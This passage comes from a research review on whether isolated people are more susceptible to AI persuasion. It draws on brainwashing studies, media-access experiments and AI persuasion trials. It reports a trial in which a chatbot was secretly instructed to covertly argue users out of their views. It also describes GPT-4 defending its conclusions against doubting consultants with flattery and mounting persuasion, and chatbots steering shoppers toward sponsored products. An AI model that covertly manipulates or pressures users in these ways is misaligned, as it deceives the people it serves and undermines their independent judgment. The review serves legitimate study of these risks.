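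The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki replied that these figures were irrelevant. In *The Blacklisting of a Concept* (1997) and later papers, he argued that brainwashing explains how a group keeps its committed members, not how it recruits strangers. A group might use it on only a few people, after they had joined freely. It would make leaving so emotionally painful that a member who wanted to go felt unable to. High turnover among new recruits is compatible with this theory.

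Zablocki's version avoids the objection from joining rates, but it is harder to test. Marriages, careers and ordinary churches also become painful to leave. To show that the alleged treatment has a distinct effect, a researcher would need to measure how painful leaving would be for members before and after it, and compare them with similar members who did not receive it. Interviews with former members can't show this, because the people who would find it hardest to leave are still inside.

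The early researchers both sides cite had already rejected the popular picture of brainwashing. Lifton considered thought reform one of the most powerful efforts at human manipulation ever undertaken, but wrote that it was neither irresistible nor magical. Schein found nothing new or diabolical in the methods. *The Manipulation of Human Behavior* (Biderman and Zimmer, 1961) compares the idea of "brainwashed" people to the older idea of people possessed by demons.

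Biderman and Zimmer also point out that when controllers demand sincere belief and punish its absence, they give everyone a reason to fake it. The controllers suspect this and apply more pressure, which produces more faking. Researchers who study such groups also struggle to tell whether belief is sincere, since members may declare their faith because they are being watched. An experiment with a chatbot would have an advantage here, because participants could rate their beliefs privately and lose nothing by disagreeing.

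There is strong evidence that these methods do not reliably convert people. The evidence is much weaker on whether a person with few outside ties is easier to convert than a similar person with many, which is the claim that bears on Owen.

### "When Prophecy Fails"

A famous case seemed to show that the company of fellow believers can help people keep a belief after events contradict it. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago. Martin predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. No flood or saucer came. According to the book, committed members who had one another's support kept their faith and began seeking converts, while members who faced the failure alone tended to give up their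 belief.

Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, checked this account against Festinger's newly unsealed papers and UFO magazines of the time. He found that the group had been recruiting for months before the prophecy failed. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's main followers, had sent out an announcement in August 1954. *When Prophecy Fails* says that apparently no recipient published it, but a magazine printed it in September and ran a second letter from him in October. Martin's messages from space had repeatedly told her to spread the news.

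The researchers had also influenced the events they were supposed to observe. Martin's followers regarded Riecken, who had joined under cover, as a spiritual authority called Brother Henry. On the night the prophecy failed, he voiced doubt, went outside, and asked Laughead for help with his faith. He then came back in and said his doubts were gone. Martin brightened and wrote the message explaining that the group's goodness had saved the world. The book presents this message as the believers' own way of coping.

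Another observer had introduced herself with an invented dream about rescue from a flood. According to the researchers' notes, Martin took the arrival of such newcomers as independent confirmation of the prophecy. But they had come to study the prophecy, so their arrival was no evidence that it was true. Martin made the same mistake Nadia makes when she double-counts a friend's copied opinion.

Afterwards the group broke up. Martin told a UFO magazine in 1955 that she had not really expected a saucer to pick her up physically, and none of the 24 volumes of her later teachings mentions the prediction. Kelly concludes that the belief died and that the authors knowingly misrepresented what happened.

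His evidence is strongest on the earlier recruiting and the researchers' interference. It is less conclusive about what members privately believed, because he infers much of this from their later silence, and people may stay quiet about a belief that has embarrassed them. He found no record that Laughead or his wife formally recanted, and they went on believing in messages from aliens. But several of the group's most encouraging members were only pretending to believe, so the case can't show how believers support one another and should no longer count as evidence that like-minded company keeps people believing whatever the facts.

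### What could carry over to a chatbot

The prisons combined isolation with hunger, fear, humiliation and round-the-clock argument. Farber and colleagues describe the components of their theory as separable but interacting, and a researcher could vary several of them one at a time in experiments with a chatbot.

Reduced contact with others is the most obvious form of control in these settings. A chatbot can't intercept letters or lock a door, but it can take up evenings that a user might have spent with friends, or encourage the user to skip a dinner. The user still makes the decision. A study could compare people who have more and less contact with others while the AI says nothing against anyone. Any difference in how much the AI persuades them would then come from the contact itself.

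Discrediting other sources takes only words, so a chatbot can do it as well as a cell mate can. It is also easy to separate from isolation, because a user can have many friends and still learn to dismiss them. If discrediting works by itself, a critic's argument should persuade participants less after the AI has questioned the critic's motives, even though the argument is the same. The Korean lectures suggest that a clumsy attempt would fail with people who know the critic well.

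The dependence found in these settings carries over in part to chatbots. A chatbot can be a user's main source of comfort and of feedback on their ideas, and some lawsuits have compared chatbots to cult leaders on these grounds. But a chatbot doesn't control food or sleep, so it can't create the misery that made a guard's small favours so powerful. It is also available at any hour, whereas the relief captors offered was effective partly because it was rare and unpredictable. A lonely user already needs company before talking to the chatbot, and a study could measure that need separately from how many people the user sees.

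An AI that can't confine or hurt anyone poses no physical threat to the user, and no ethical trial could add one. This limits what can be inferred from the prison camps, because Schein attributes most collaboration there to the struggle to survive. For someone who stops using the AI, the main loss would be a familiar companion and a long history of conversations. That may be painful, but it is much less serious than losing one's home or being killed by a partner.

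A single chatbot can't reproduce the group cell, but software could easily present a user with several characters who all agree and who praise each step towards their view. On Schein's account, this would resemble thought reform more closely than a single persuasive AI would, however isolated its user was.

The newcomers to San Francisco whom Lofland and Stark studied show that a persuader may not need to isolate anyone. A user who has moved to a new city, lost a spouse or fallen out with their family has already lost the people who would have objected.

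## What happens when news sources are removed or added

Governments and broadcasters often change people's news sources, for instance when a new television channel reaches some towns and not others. Researchers can study the effects of these changes on people in their own homes over weeks or years, whereas laboratory studies can usually add or remove a source only for minutes or days. Because the people affected keep their friends and families, this evidence is a better guide to the effects of losing a newspaper than of losing a sceptical friend. Researchers could not ethically take away someone's friends for a year to see whether an AI then persuades them more.

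### The persuasion rate

A channel may have little effect on a town because it persuades few of its viewers or because it has few viewers. Economists separate these explanations with the persuasion rate, which DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in *Persuasion*, used to compare studies of very different kinds of message. It estimates how many people a message won over, as a percentage of those who received it and were not already persuaded:

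persuasion rate = 100 × (difference in behaviour / difference in exposure) × 1 / (share not already persuaded)

Suppose a radio station that campaigns to abolish inheritance tax reaches only one of two otherwise identical towns. In the town it reaches, 30% of voters listen to it, and 56% vote for abolition in a referendum, compared with 50% in the other town. Dividing the 6-point difference in support by the 30-point difference in listening gives 0.2. The station could only win over the half of voters who would not have supported abolition anyway, so we divide by 0.5 and get a persuasion rate of 40%. If the first town has 1,000 voters, 300 listened, 150 of those would have supported abolition anyway, and the station won over 60 of the other 150.

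The calculation assumes that listeners resemble everyone else in the town. If the station mostly attracted people who already supported abolition, it had fewer than 150 listeners left to win over, and it persuaded more than 40% of them. If it attracted people who are easily swayed, 40% is too high for the rest of the town. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* shows that the usual measure often overstates the chance that a message changes the behaviour of someone who would not otherwise have acted. The rate also attributes every changed vote to listeners, including the votes of people who never heard the station but talked to somebody who had.

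An evaluator might instead want to know what share of the people who hold a belief hold it because of a particular source. *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (Jun and Lee, 2024) calls this the backward persuasion rate. In the example, 210 listeners voted for abolition, 60 of them because of the station, so the backward rate is 29%. For an AI that spreads a false claim about a medicine, the backward rate would be, among users who believe the claim, the share who would not have believed it without the AI.

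### Russian television and German radio

During Russia's 1999 parliamentary election, NTV was the only national television channel independent of the government, and about three-quarters of the population could receive it. In *Media and Political Persuasion*, Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya (2011) compared voting in areas with and without the signal. Access to NTV seemed largely random once they accounted for measurable differences between the areas.

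NTV's availability cut the government party's vote by 8.9 percentage points and raised the combined vote of the main opposition parties by 6.3 points. It also lowered turnout by 3.8 points, so the opposition's gains are only part of the channel's effect. These effects are large, since the government party won only about 23% of the vote nationally.

An earlier version of the analysis, which estimated much smaller overall effects, found that NTV had less effect on people who knew more about politics and on people who used other sources of political news. It had more effect on retired people, who watched far more television than people with jobs. This is close to the comparison between Nadia and Owen, and it is consistent with the concern about isolation. But people chose their own news sources, and those who followed several may also have had firmer party loyalties. NTV may have influenced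 retired people more simply because they watched more of it.

The government party did better where NTV, the opposing channel, was missing, so NTV reduced the net change that pro-government television could achieve. We can't tell whether it also reduced the effect of the government's own channels, because that would require a comparison with areas that had no government television.

In Germany, radio content changed while many of the listeners stayed the same. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, compared places with better and worse access to radio. Between 1928 and 1930, the democratic government introduced political radio news that favoured it. The Nazi party's share of the vote rose from 2.6% to 18.3% over those years, but Nazi support grew more slowly in areas with radio.

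Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, and the radio began to broadcast pro-Nazi material. Access to radio had previously hurt the Nazis, but by the election on 5 March, less than five weeks later, it helped them. Radio later helped the party recruit members and encouraged ordinary citizens to denounce Jews to the authorities.

A household with one radio and one newspaper had the same number of sources in 1930 and in 1933, but the radio pushed its members in opposite directions in those two years. Similarly, counting Owen's sources would show how exposed he is to any slant in his chatbot, but not whether the chatbot is slanted or in which direction.

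The German case can't show how much silencing opponents added to the radio's power, because the radio's message changed during the same weeks that the Nazis were banning newspapers and attacking rival parties. Comparing places with and without good reception helps separate the effect of radio from that of the violence, which occurred in both, but it doesn't show what the same broadcasts would have achieved in a free campaign.

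### Having a source and using it

In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2018) tested whether people use a new source when they get access to one. China blocks many foreign news sites, including the BBC and the *New York Times*. People can get around the block with software that costs at most $25 a month, but only about 3% of Chinese internet users regularly paid for it. Chen and Yang recruited about 1,800 university students in Beijing and randomly assigned those who did not already use such software to four groups.

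| Free access for 18 months | Encouragement to read foreign news | Students |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 185 |
| No | Yes | 328 |
| Yes | No | 313 |
| Yes | Yes | 650 |

For comparison, Chen and Yang also followed 331 students who already had the software. The encouragement lasted four months. For the first two, students got newsletters about foreign news sites and how their coverage differed from Chinese media's. For the next two, they could take four short quizzes and earn $2.50 for each correct answer, which they could find on the front page of the *New York Times*'s Chinese edition. One group got the encouragement without the access, so Chen and Yang could check whether the newsletters and quizzes alone changed opinions.

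Free access alone had almost no effect. Nearly half the students never used the software, and those who did spent almost no time on blocked news sites. Fear of surveillance probably wasn't the main reason, since the students knew that the software logged their browsing, and 77% of the men and 62% of the women still used it to look at pornography at least once.

Students who got both access and encouragement did read foreign news and continued after the quizzes ended. According to the American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019), some read about the 50th anniversary of the Cultural Revolution, which Chinese media hardly mentioned. They came to trust foreign outlets more, and about 23% of the newly exposed students paid to keep their access when the free period ended. Chen and Yang conclude that students had underestimated the value of news they had never seen.

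Reading uncensored news changed the students' views. SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, reports that newly exposed students were 42% more likely to know about protests in Hong Kong and 64% more likely to consider studying abroad. They also became more pessimistic about China's economy and more critical of its government. Chen and Yang ranked all the students on a combined measure of knowledge, beliefs, attitudes and planned behaviour. Access with encouragement moved the median student from the 47th percentile to the 55th, which is a moderate shift over a year and a half.

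If Chen and Yang had tested only free access, they might have concluded that uncensored news doesn't change minds, when in fact hardly anyone had read it. The persuasion rate is supposed to correct for low exposure, but researchers can't estimate it when almost nobody uses a source. They could make the same mistake with Owen. He has a browser, a search engine and many rival chatbots, so a survey of the sources he can reach would put him in the same group as Nadia. Researchers would need a record of what he reads, and whom he talks to about inheritance tax, to distinguish him from her.

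Students learned about sensitive events from well-informed roommates, but much less than from reading the news themselves. When a student regularly read foreign news and knew about a sensitive event, a roommate was on average 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a quiz question about it correctly. Chen and Yang measured only what reached roommates, so students may have told other friends more.

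The students also had some idea of how much the government censored, but they did not fully correct for it. Warnings made the chatbots less persuasive in the earlier experiments, but knowing that a source leaves things out is less useful when a person cannot guess what is missing.

Taking a source away can even prompt people to look for more. Chen and Yang cite research by William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts, who found that China's sudden block of Instagram in September 2014 led many users to get circumvention software and then visit other blocked sites for the first time. In Chen and Yang's own study, some students noticed in April 2016 that the government had blocked *The Economist* and then spent significantly more time reading it. People may resent losing a source if it happens suddenly and they know who took it, whereas someone who gradually stops seeing friends has no sudden loss to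 react to.

### What the audience already believes

American viewers of Fox News, a conservative channel, can usually also get CNN, which is more critical of Republicans. In *The Manifold Effects of Partisan Media on Viewers' Beliefs and Attitudes* (2022), the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla describe an experiment in which they randomly chose 304 of 763 regular Fox viewers and offered them $15 an hour to watch up to seven hours of CNN a week during September 2020. They quizzed these viewers about the programmes to check that they had watched.

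Most of the participants were committed conservatives, but after a month they were 5 percentage points more likely than the control group to believe that people can suffer from long Covid, and 6 points more likely to believe that many other countries had controlled the virus better than the United States. They were also 7 points more likely to support voting by mail. Broockman and Kalla attribute much of this to differences in what the channels covered. CNN reported at length on the pandemic, while Fox gave more time to violence at protests, so CNN often gave these viewers new information rather than contradicting what they had already heard.

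Two months later, most of the differences had faded and most participants had gone back to their old viewing habits. The Chinese students, by contrast, kept reading foreign news after the payments stopped. One possible explanation is that the students had discovered an unfamiliar source they came to value, whereas the Fox viewers had long known about CNN and chosen not to watch it. However, the two experiments also differed in length, country and medium. If Owen doesn't come to want opposing arguments, a friend or a service that sends them to him may have to keep doing so.

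The other studies also suggest that a message persuades more when people are less inclined to resist it. The Russian government's party was only a few months old in 1999, so few voters could have had settled opinions of it. In China, about 69% of the students said at the start that they did not trust the central government, which probably made them more receptive to critical reporting. Students who trusted it might have changed their views less, or rejected the foreign outlets altogether.

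The clearest evidence comes from the German study, in which Adena and colleagues found that Nazi radio increased anti-Semitic acts most in places with a long history of anti-Semitism, and reduced them in places where anti-Semitism had historically been low. A simple weighted average can't produce a reduction, because a source with any positive weight pulls listeners towards its claim. Zaller's model fits better if listeners rejected messages that clashed with their values, although rejection alone would leave their views unchanged. For anti-Semitic acts to fall, the broadcasts must also have provoked a reaction, such as anger at the regime or sympathy for its victims.

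Prior beliefs therefore complicate any prediction about isolated users. If Owen has always favoured inheritance tax, months alone with an AI that argues against it might leave him unmoved, or annoy him. If he has never thought about the tax, the AI may be persuasive even if he has many friends. A study comparing isolated with well-connected people would need to measure what both groups believed at the start. Otherwise, a difference in prior beliefs could look like an effect of isolation.

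### Broadcasts and conversations

A broadcaster sends every viewer the same programme and can't respond to individual objections, whereas a chatbot can address the particular doubts a user has after watching a television debate. An opposing source might therefore weaken a chatbot's influence less than NTV weakened the Russian government's message. Or it might weaken it more, because a user who has heard a good objection can raise it with the chatbot and may notice if the answer is poor. None of the four studies includes a persuader that replies to individuals, so they don't show which outcome is more likely.

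The persuasion rates of television channels can't be applied to chatbots either. A viewer may half-listen while cooking, whereas someone who types to a chatbot has to pay at least some attention. But NTV reached people who had turned on the television to watch a film, while a chatbot that discusses politics only when asked might never discuss it with most of its users.

Broadcasts are also public, whereas only Owen sees what his chatbot tells him about inheritance tax. When NTV criticised the government, a viewer's neighbours could watch the same report and argue about it the next day, and a rival channel could answer it. The effects that researchers measured across whole areas include the influence of those arguments.

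## What AI persuasion trials show about users' other sources

AI persuasion trials, unlike the studies of television and radio, test a persuader that can respond to an individual listener, but they rarely vary what other information participants get. No published trial seems to have randomly assigned people to be more or less isolated while an AI tried to persuade them, or to have reported an AI's persuasive effect separately for lonely people. The best available evidence comes from trials that asked about participants' friends, took place during participants' everyday lives, or showed people an AI's summary alongside other sources.

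### Friends who share the belief

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) came closest to testing the question directly. In its second experiment, 903 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they believed. GPT-5.2 then argued against the theory in a conversation, argued against it in a single message, or chatted about something unrelated. Belief started at about 80 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the persuasive conversation lowered it by about 13 points more than the unrelated chat did.

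Before the conversation, participants used a slider to show how many people close to them had said they agreed with the theory, from none to all. They also rated whether they had heard many arguments against it and had discussed it with people who disagreed. The table shows how the AI's effect changed when a participant scored one standard deviation higher on each measure. (A standard deviation is roughly how far a typical person is from the average.)

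| Participant's answers before the conversation | Change in the AI's effect (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| More friends and family agree with the theory | −1.8 | −4.8 to 1.2 |
| More exposure to counter-arguments | −0.7 | −3.5 to 2.1 |
| Counter-arguments heard so far seemed weaker | −3.5 | −6.4 to −0.6 |

Neither friends' agreement nor earlier counter-arguments detectably changed the AI's effect. Even in the quarter of participants with the most agreement from friends, the AI lowered belief by 7.3 points compared with the control group.

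But the first interval is wide. The AI's estimated effect is 3.6 points smaller for someone one standard deviation above the average for friends' agreement than for someone one standard deviation below it. The interval extends to a gap of nearly 10 points, which is most of the average effect. A Bayesian analysis favoured no difference by about seven to one, though such odds depend on how big a difference the researchers thought plausible beforehand.

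The analyses were also post hoc, meaning that Costello and colleagues had not committed to them before collecting the data. They tested about a dozen characteristics this way, so the one clear result in the table could be due to chance. That result could also mean that people determined to keep a belief call any argument against it weak.

Having friends who share a belief is also very different from having no friends. The AI argued against the theory, so friends who believed it took the opposite side. People whose friends all think the theory is nonsense, people who have never mentioned it to anyone, and people with no friends are all at the bottom of the slider, so Owen would get the same score as someone with twenty sceptical friends.

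The questions about counter-arguments are more relevant to Owen because they identify people who have heard only one side. But the experiment included only people who still believed their theory, so it left out anyone whom earlier arguments had convinced. Those arguments had failed even on the participants who had heard the most of them. The AI still worked about as well on these participants as on the others, perhaps because it had better evidence than their friends did.

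Costello and colleagues acknowledge that an experiment separates people from the social networks that may reinforce their beliefs. Participants in the original 2024 version of the experiment went back to those networks, and two months later the AI's effect was largely unchanged, although they may never have discussed the conspiracy theory with their friends.

### Eight weeks of everyday use

Velez and colleagues studied persuasion among people who kept all their usual sources of information. They built a chatbot platform that included web search and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants spent four weeks getting used to the chatbot through tasks such as planning trips. The team then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for eight weeks and paid everyone to have at least ten conversations a week.

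For 1,422 people, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the person's view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. It was supposed to bring up UBI only when the conversation offered a natural opening, such as a question about jobs or taxes, and then argue its side in a sentence or two. Another 1,106 people used an unmodified chatbot. The remaining 632 did too, but ended with one conversation in which an AI openly challenged their view of UBI.

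Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.000 to 0.069), while a single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. The open conversation changed support for the government paying all adults $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points, but covert persuasion changed it by only 1 point, which is indistinguishable from zero.

One reason for the gap is that the chatbot rarely delivered the covert message. It mentioned UBI in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. After five weeks, two-thirds of the group had never seen a mention, so the team added an economics story to every participant's daily news digest and suggested economic topics to discuss. Even then, 40% of the group finished without seeing UBI mentioned.

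Velez and colleagues also estimated the message's effect on the people it reached. They divided the overall effect by 51 percentage points, the increase in the share of people who heard the assigned argument.

| Comparison | Effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Everyone assigned to covert persuasion | 0.034 |
| People whom the covert argument reached | 0.068 |
| People whom it reached, among those whose chats offered an opening in the last 24 hours | 0.14 |
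| One open conversation | 0.36 |

The effect roughly doubles from the first row to the second, and again to the third. Scarce exposure therefore accounts for a factor of about two in the tenfold gap, and the time since the last opening may account for another factor of two. The third row is less certain because participants chose what to talk about, and those with a recent opening may differ from the rest.

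The remaining factor of about two and a half probably reflects how weak the messages were. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences naming UBI totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open one. The effect was no larger on people whose earlier chats suggested the most openings, even though they went on to have more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest openings. Weekly surveys also showed no sign of the effect building up.

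None of these comparisons shows how much friends, news or search weakened the AI's influence, because the trial did not vary those sources. Competition from them was probably modest on this topic, since politicians rarely discuss UBI and most participants would have heard little about it elsewhere. It could still explain part of the difference between the second and third rows, because that difference would look the same whether people had forgotten the argument or heard a better one.

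Velez and colleagues had earlier run a side experiment on social media, a topic that people hear much more about. They paid participants to discuss it with the chatbot, which either argued that social media is good for mental health or gave a balanced account. The one-sided version shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations. Three weeks later the effect was 0.10, and after about nine weeks it was 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. A slanted chatbot's effect can therefore last for weeks after the conversation, even among people who are free to read and hear the opposite. The experiment can't show whether the effect would have lasted longer without those other sources.

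Having few political conversations with AI may protect isolated users less than it protected these participants, because isolated users might not have so few. About 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting, according to an Anthropic analysis that Velez and colleagues cite. Someone with nobody else to discuss politics with might raise it with an AI far more often.

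The covert group also found the chatbot slightly more biased than the control group did, and was less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues argue that a company that manipulates its users therefore risks losing them. This is a weaker deterrent if users depend on the chatbot for companionship.

### When an AI summarises the other sources

Users may see their other sources only through an AI. Search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results, and online shops put them above customer reviews.

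In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 Americans a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page on a topic had the same twelve results. Four described benefits, four described harms and four were neutral. For four-fifths of participants, the page also had an AI summary of about 100 words. Everything in the summary was also in the results, but it covered only the benefits or only the harms.

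These one-sided summaries moved attitudes in their direction by about 0.4 points on a six-point scale, or a quarter of a standard deviation, even though the opposing facts were on the same screen. A summary at the top of the page had slightly more effect than one in the middle.

Summaries of benefits were more persuasive among people who knew less about the topic, as we would expect if earlier sources offer some protection. Summaries of harms showed no such pattern for attitudes. Xu and colleagues did not show anyone a summary without the search results, so they can't say how much the results weakened the summary's effect. Few people can have weighed the two sides carefully, because the results weren't clickable and a typical participant finished the whole study in under five minutes.

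An experiment about shopping comes closer to measuring the isolation difference. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 Americans to rate four products that a friend wanted them to buy. Participants rated each product after reading its description, again after seeing either an AI summary of customer reviews or four reviews, and a third time after seeing the other. The researchers made the summary and the reviews each positive or negative, so that they agreed for half the products and conflicted for the rest.

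On average, the AI summary moved attitudes by about 0.89 points on a five-point scale when people saw it before the reviews and had only the product description, and by 0.39 points when they saw it after the reviews. The isolation difference is therefore about half a point. In the weighted-average model, if people gave the summary and their first impression equal weight, a drop this large would mean they gave the reviews about two and a half times as much weight as either.

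The reviews had about as much influence whether they came first or second, so people weren't simply ignoring whatever came second. But the summary may have had less effect after the reviews partly because, when the two agreed, the reviews had already produced most of the change in people's ratings. The experiment also had no group that rated the products again without new information.

When the summary and the reviews conflicted, participants mostly sided with the reviews, which shifted their attitudes about twice as much as the summary did. Participants also rated the reviews more helpful and often underestimated how much the summary had influenced them.

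Opposing information thus countered the AI more effectively in the shopping experiment than on the mock search page. On the search page, only a third of the results opposed the summary, and readers could skip them. In the shopping experiment, Wang and colleagues showed people four reviews that agreed with one another, described customers' own experiences, and appeared in a separate stage of the survey. Opposing sources may need that much prominence to counter an AI, but they seldom get it in everyday searches.

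Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 for *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*. People clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. In about 1% of visits to pages with a summary, they clicked on a source it cited. These figures alone don't show that summaries reduce clicks, since Google may show summaries more often for questions that need only a quick answer.

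However, a randomised experiment supports that conclusion. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 Americans who installed a browser extension for two weeks. For one group, the extension hid Google's AI summaries. On searches that triggered a summary, people who could see it clicked on an average of 0.38 ordinary results, compared with 0.61 for people who couldn't. Since about 42% of searches triggered one, the summaries reduced visits to other websites by roughly one for every ten searches. People whose summaries were hidden were just as satisfied with their searches.

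So far, we have treated a user's other sources as a background condition that makes an AI more or less persuasive. In Agarwal and Sen's study, which measured clicks and not beliefs, the AI itself reduced people's contact with other sources, though no one intended to isolate them. A summary may still draw on several websites, so a user who stops clicking could get information from as many sources as before, but the AI chooses which parts they see.

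Links to sources may reassure people who never follow them. The review *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) describes a large experiment in which citations made people trust AI search results more, even when the citations were wrong or invented. A user who sees five links may feel that five sources agree, even though they have read only the AI's version.

Shoppers who learn about products from a chatbot are in a similar position. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a randomly chosen fifth of the products were sponsored. When an ordinary search page gave sponsored products better placement, 22.4% of shoppers chose one, about the share expected by chance. When a chatbot promoted them, 55.5% did, even though the products were labeled "Sponsored" and the researchers had told shoppers to expect promotion.

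The label and the briefing only slightly reduced the chatbot's influence on shoppers, whereas warnings roughly halved chatbots' influence in Orchinik and Rand's political experiments. Shoppers may not have minded the promotion, since they valued their choices at least as much as shoppers who weren't exposed to persuasion. Or warnings may work best when people have their own knowledge to rely on, as many do in politics but few do with an unfamiliar product.

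### Checking an AI's answer with the same AI

When Owen doubts something the AI told him, he asks the AI about it. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study of professionals who did the same. The researchers had 72 Boston Consulting Group employees use GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in, and logged all 4,339 of their prompts.

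When the consultants questioned an answer, GPT-4 produced more statistics to support the same conclusion. If they pressed further, its replies included apologies, flattery and promises of transparency, but the conclusion stayed the same. After that, it used a wider range of persuasive techniques. The researchers recommend checking facts outside the chat and having a separate AI criticise the first one's output.

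This evidence concerns what GPT-4 wrote. Walsh doesn't report how many consultants ended up with a worse recommendation, or compare them with colleagues who checked other sources. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may respond differently when users challenge them.

In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) had 266 people either debate a controversial topic with a chatbot or read a fixed statement from one. People's opinions barely changed, while the chatbot's position moved towards theirs. The instructions mentioned web search, but the trial did not compare people with and without it, so it can't show whether search helped people keep their opinions.

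Neither kind of chatbot gives Owen an independent check. If the AI defends its first answer, he hears more arguments for the same position. If it moves towards his view, he may take its agreement as confirmation, even though it is largely repeating what he told it. Nadia's friend, by contrast, hasn't read the conversation and has no earlier answer to defend.

Owen may also argue back less with an AI than he would with a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, with an AI instructed to change their minds. Some thought they were talking to an AI, and others thought they were talking to a person. The first group argued back less, and the AI persuaded them more.

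The reason seems to be that people saw little point in arguing. In pilot studies, they rated AI as harder to persuade than a person, and many said that it had no real opinions or that its position was fixed. This matters for isolated users because a person's own objections can counter what an AI says, and people often develop those objections by arguing. Nadia can practise hers on her friends, but Owen may develop fewer if he has only an AI to argue with and doesn't bother to argue much. Tomaino did not test whether having other people to talk to changes this.

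The effect may not extend to every topic. Costello and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI reduced conspiracy beliefs about as much when people thought they were talking to a human expert. People may see little point in arguing with an expert either, or arguing back may make less difference when the other side has specific evidence.

### An AI as the missing counter-voice

In *Just the Facts*, the AI presented conspiracy believers with the opposing view. Among those who began above the midpoint of the belief scale, 23% ended below it after the conversation, compared with 1.5% of the control group. A single message that participants couldn't reply to had about 79% of the conversation's effect.

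The first experiment in *Just the Facts* suggests that the AI persuaded people mainly through evidence and reasoned arguments. When the researchers told it to persuade without either, belief in conspiracy theories fell by only 3.8 points, compared with 10.9 in the standard version. Costello and colleagues suggest that conspiracy theories may survive because believers rarely hear relevant evidence against them.

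If they are right, an accurate AI could be especially useful to someone whom nobody else corrects. If AI also persuades isolated people much more than others, a deceptive AI would harm them more and an honest one would help them more. A second AI can also reverse a first one's effect, as in the experiments where one chatbot promoted a conspiracy theory and another corrected it minutes later.

An AI's help against misinformation may last only while the AI is available. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that conversations with an AI lowered belief in false claims but did not build a lasting ability to tell true claims from false ones. An isolated person who relies on an AI for corrections would need it again for the next false claim, and would be no better at spotting one that came from the AI itself.

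To limit the first AI's influence, a second AI also has to keep disagreeing. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), one AI tried to persuade people recruited through a Japanese crowdsourcing platform while another raised counter-arguments. As the title indicates, people tended to follow when the second AI gave in. Asch's students did much the same when their partner went over to the majority. A company that controlled both chatbots could deliberately have the second one object and then concede. Nadia could still ask her friends what they thought of the debate, but Owen might believe he had heard both sides.

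## When a chatbot is a person's main confidant

Owen may have started confiding in a chatbot because he had lost touch with his friends, or he may have lost touch with them because he spent his evenings with the chatbot. If both are true, loneliness makes him use the chatbot more, which leaves him less time for other people. He then has fewer people to compare it with, so he comes to trust it more, and so he uses it more.

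Such a loop can level off. Suppose a lonely spell adds 20 minutes a day to Owen's chatbot use, and every 10 extra minutes displace enough human contact to prompt another 3. His use rises by 20 minutes, then by 6, then by about 2, and levels off after a total rise of about 29 minutes. If every 10 minutes prompted another 9, the total rise would be 200 minutes. If any one link in the loop is weak, the total rise stays small, so each link needs its own evidence.

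### From loneliness to the chatbot

Before the trial reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, and 4% did so daily. Most of them used general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, not companion apps.

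Lonely people have some reason to keep returning to a chatbot. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes research in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal, and about as much as talking to a stranger. It also describes a study in which people who texted a randomly assigned human peer every day became less lonely than people who texted a chatbot, though the human pairs had first met briefly in person.

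It is hard to show that loneliness causes heavier chatbot use, and loneliness may not be the right thing to measure. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) found that people who said at the start that they wanted company or support were more likely to see human qualities in the companion app Replika (a correlation of 0.40), while loneliness had almost no correlation with seeing those qualities (0.03). A lonely person who has given up on company may therefore be less drawn to a chatbot than someone who has several friends and wants to talk.

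Most participants who tried Replika didn't keep using it. Among those who answered a follow-up survey four weeks after the study ended, 22% of the Replika group had used the app again, while 62% of the control group had gone back to the word games they had played. But the researchers assigned people to use Replika, and people who seek out a companion app may respond differently.

People who seek out a chatbot as a confidant can grow more involved over time. For *Living with AI Companions* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had used chatbots most intensively at the start were later more likely to use them for companionship and to confide in them, even after the researchers accounted for how much they already did so. About a quarter of the 439 had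 stopped using the service, and what happened to the people who didn't reply is unknown.

### From the chatbot to less human contact

Five randomised trials have tested how chatbots affect people's social lives, but they compared very different things.

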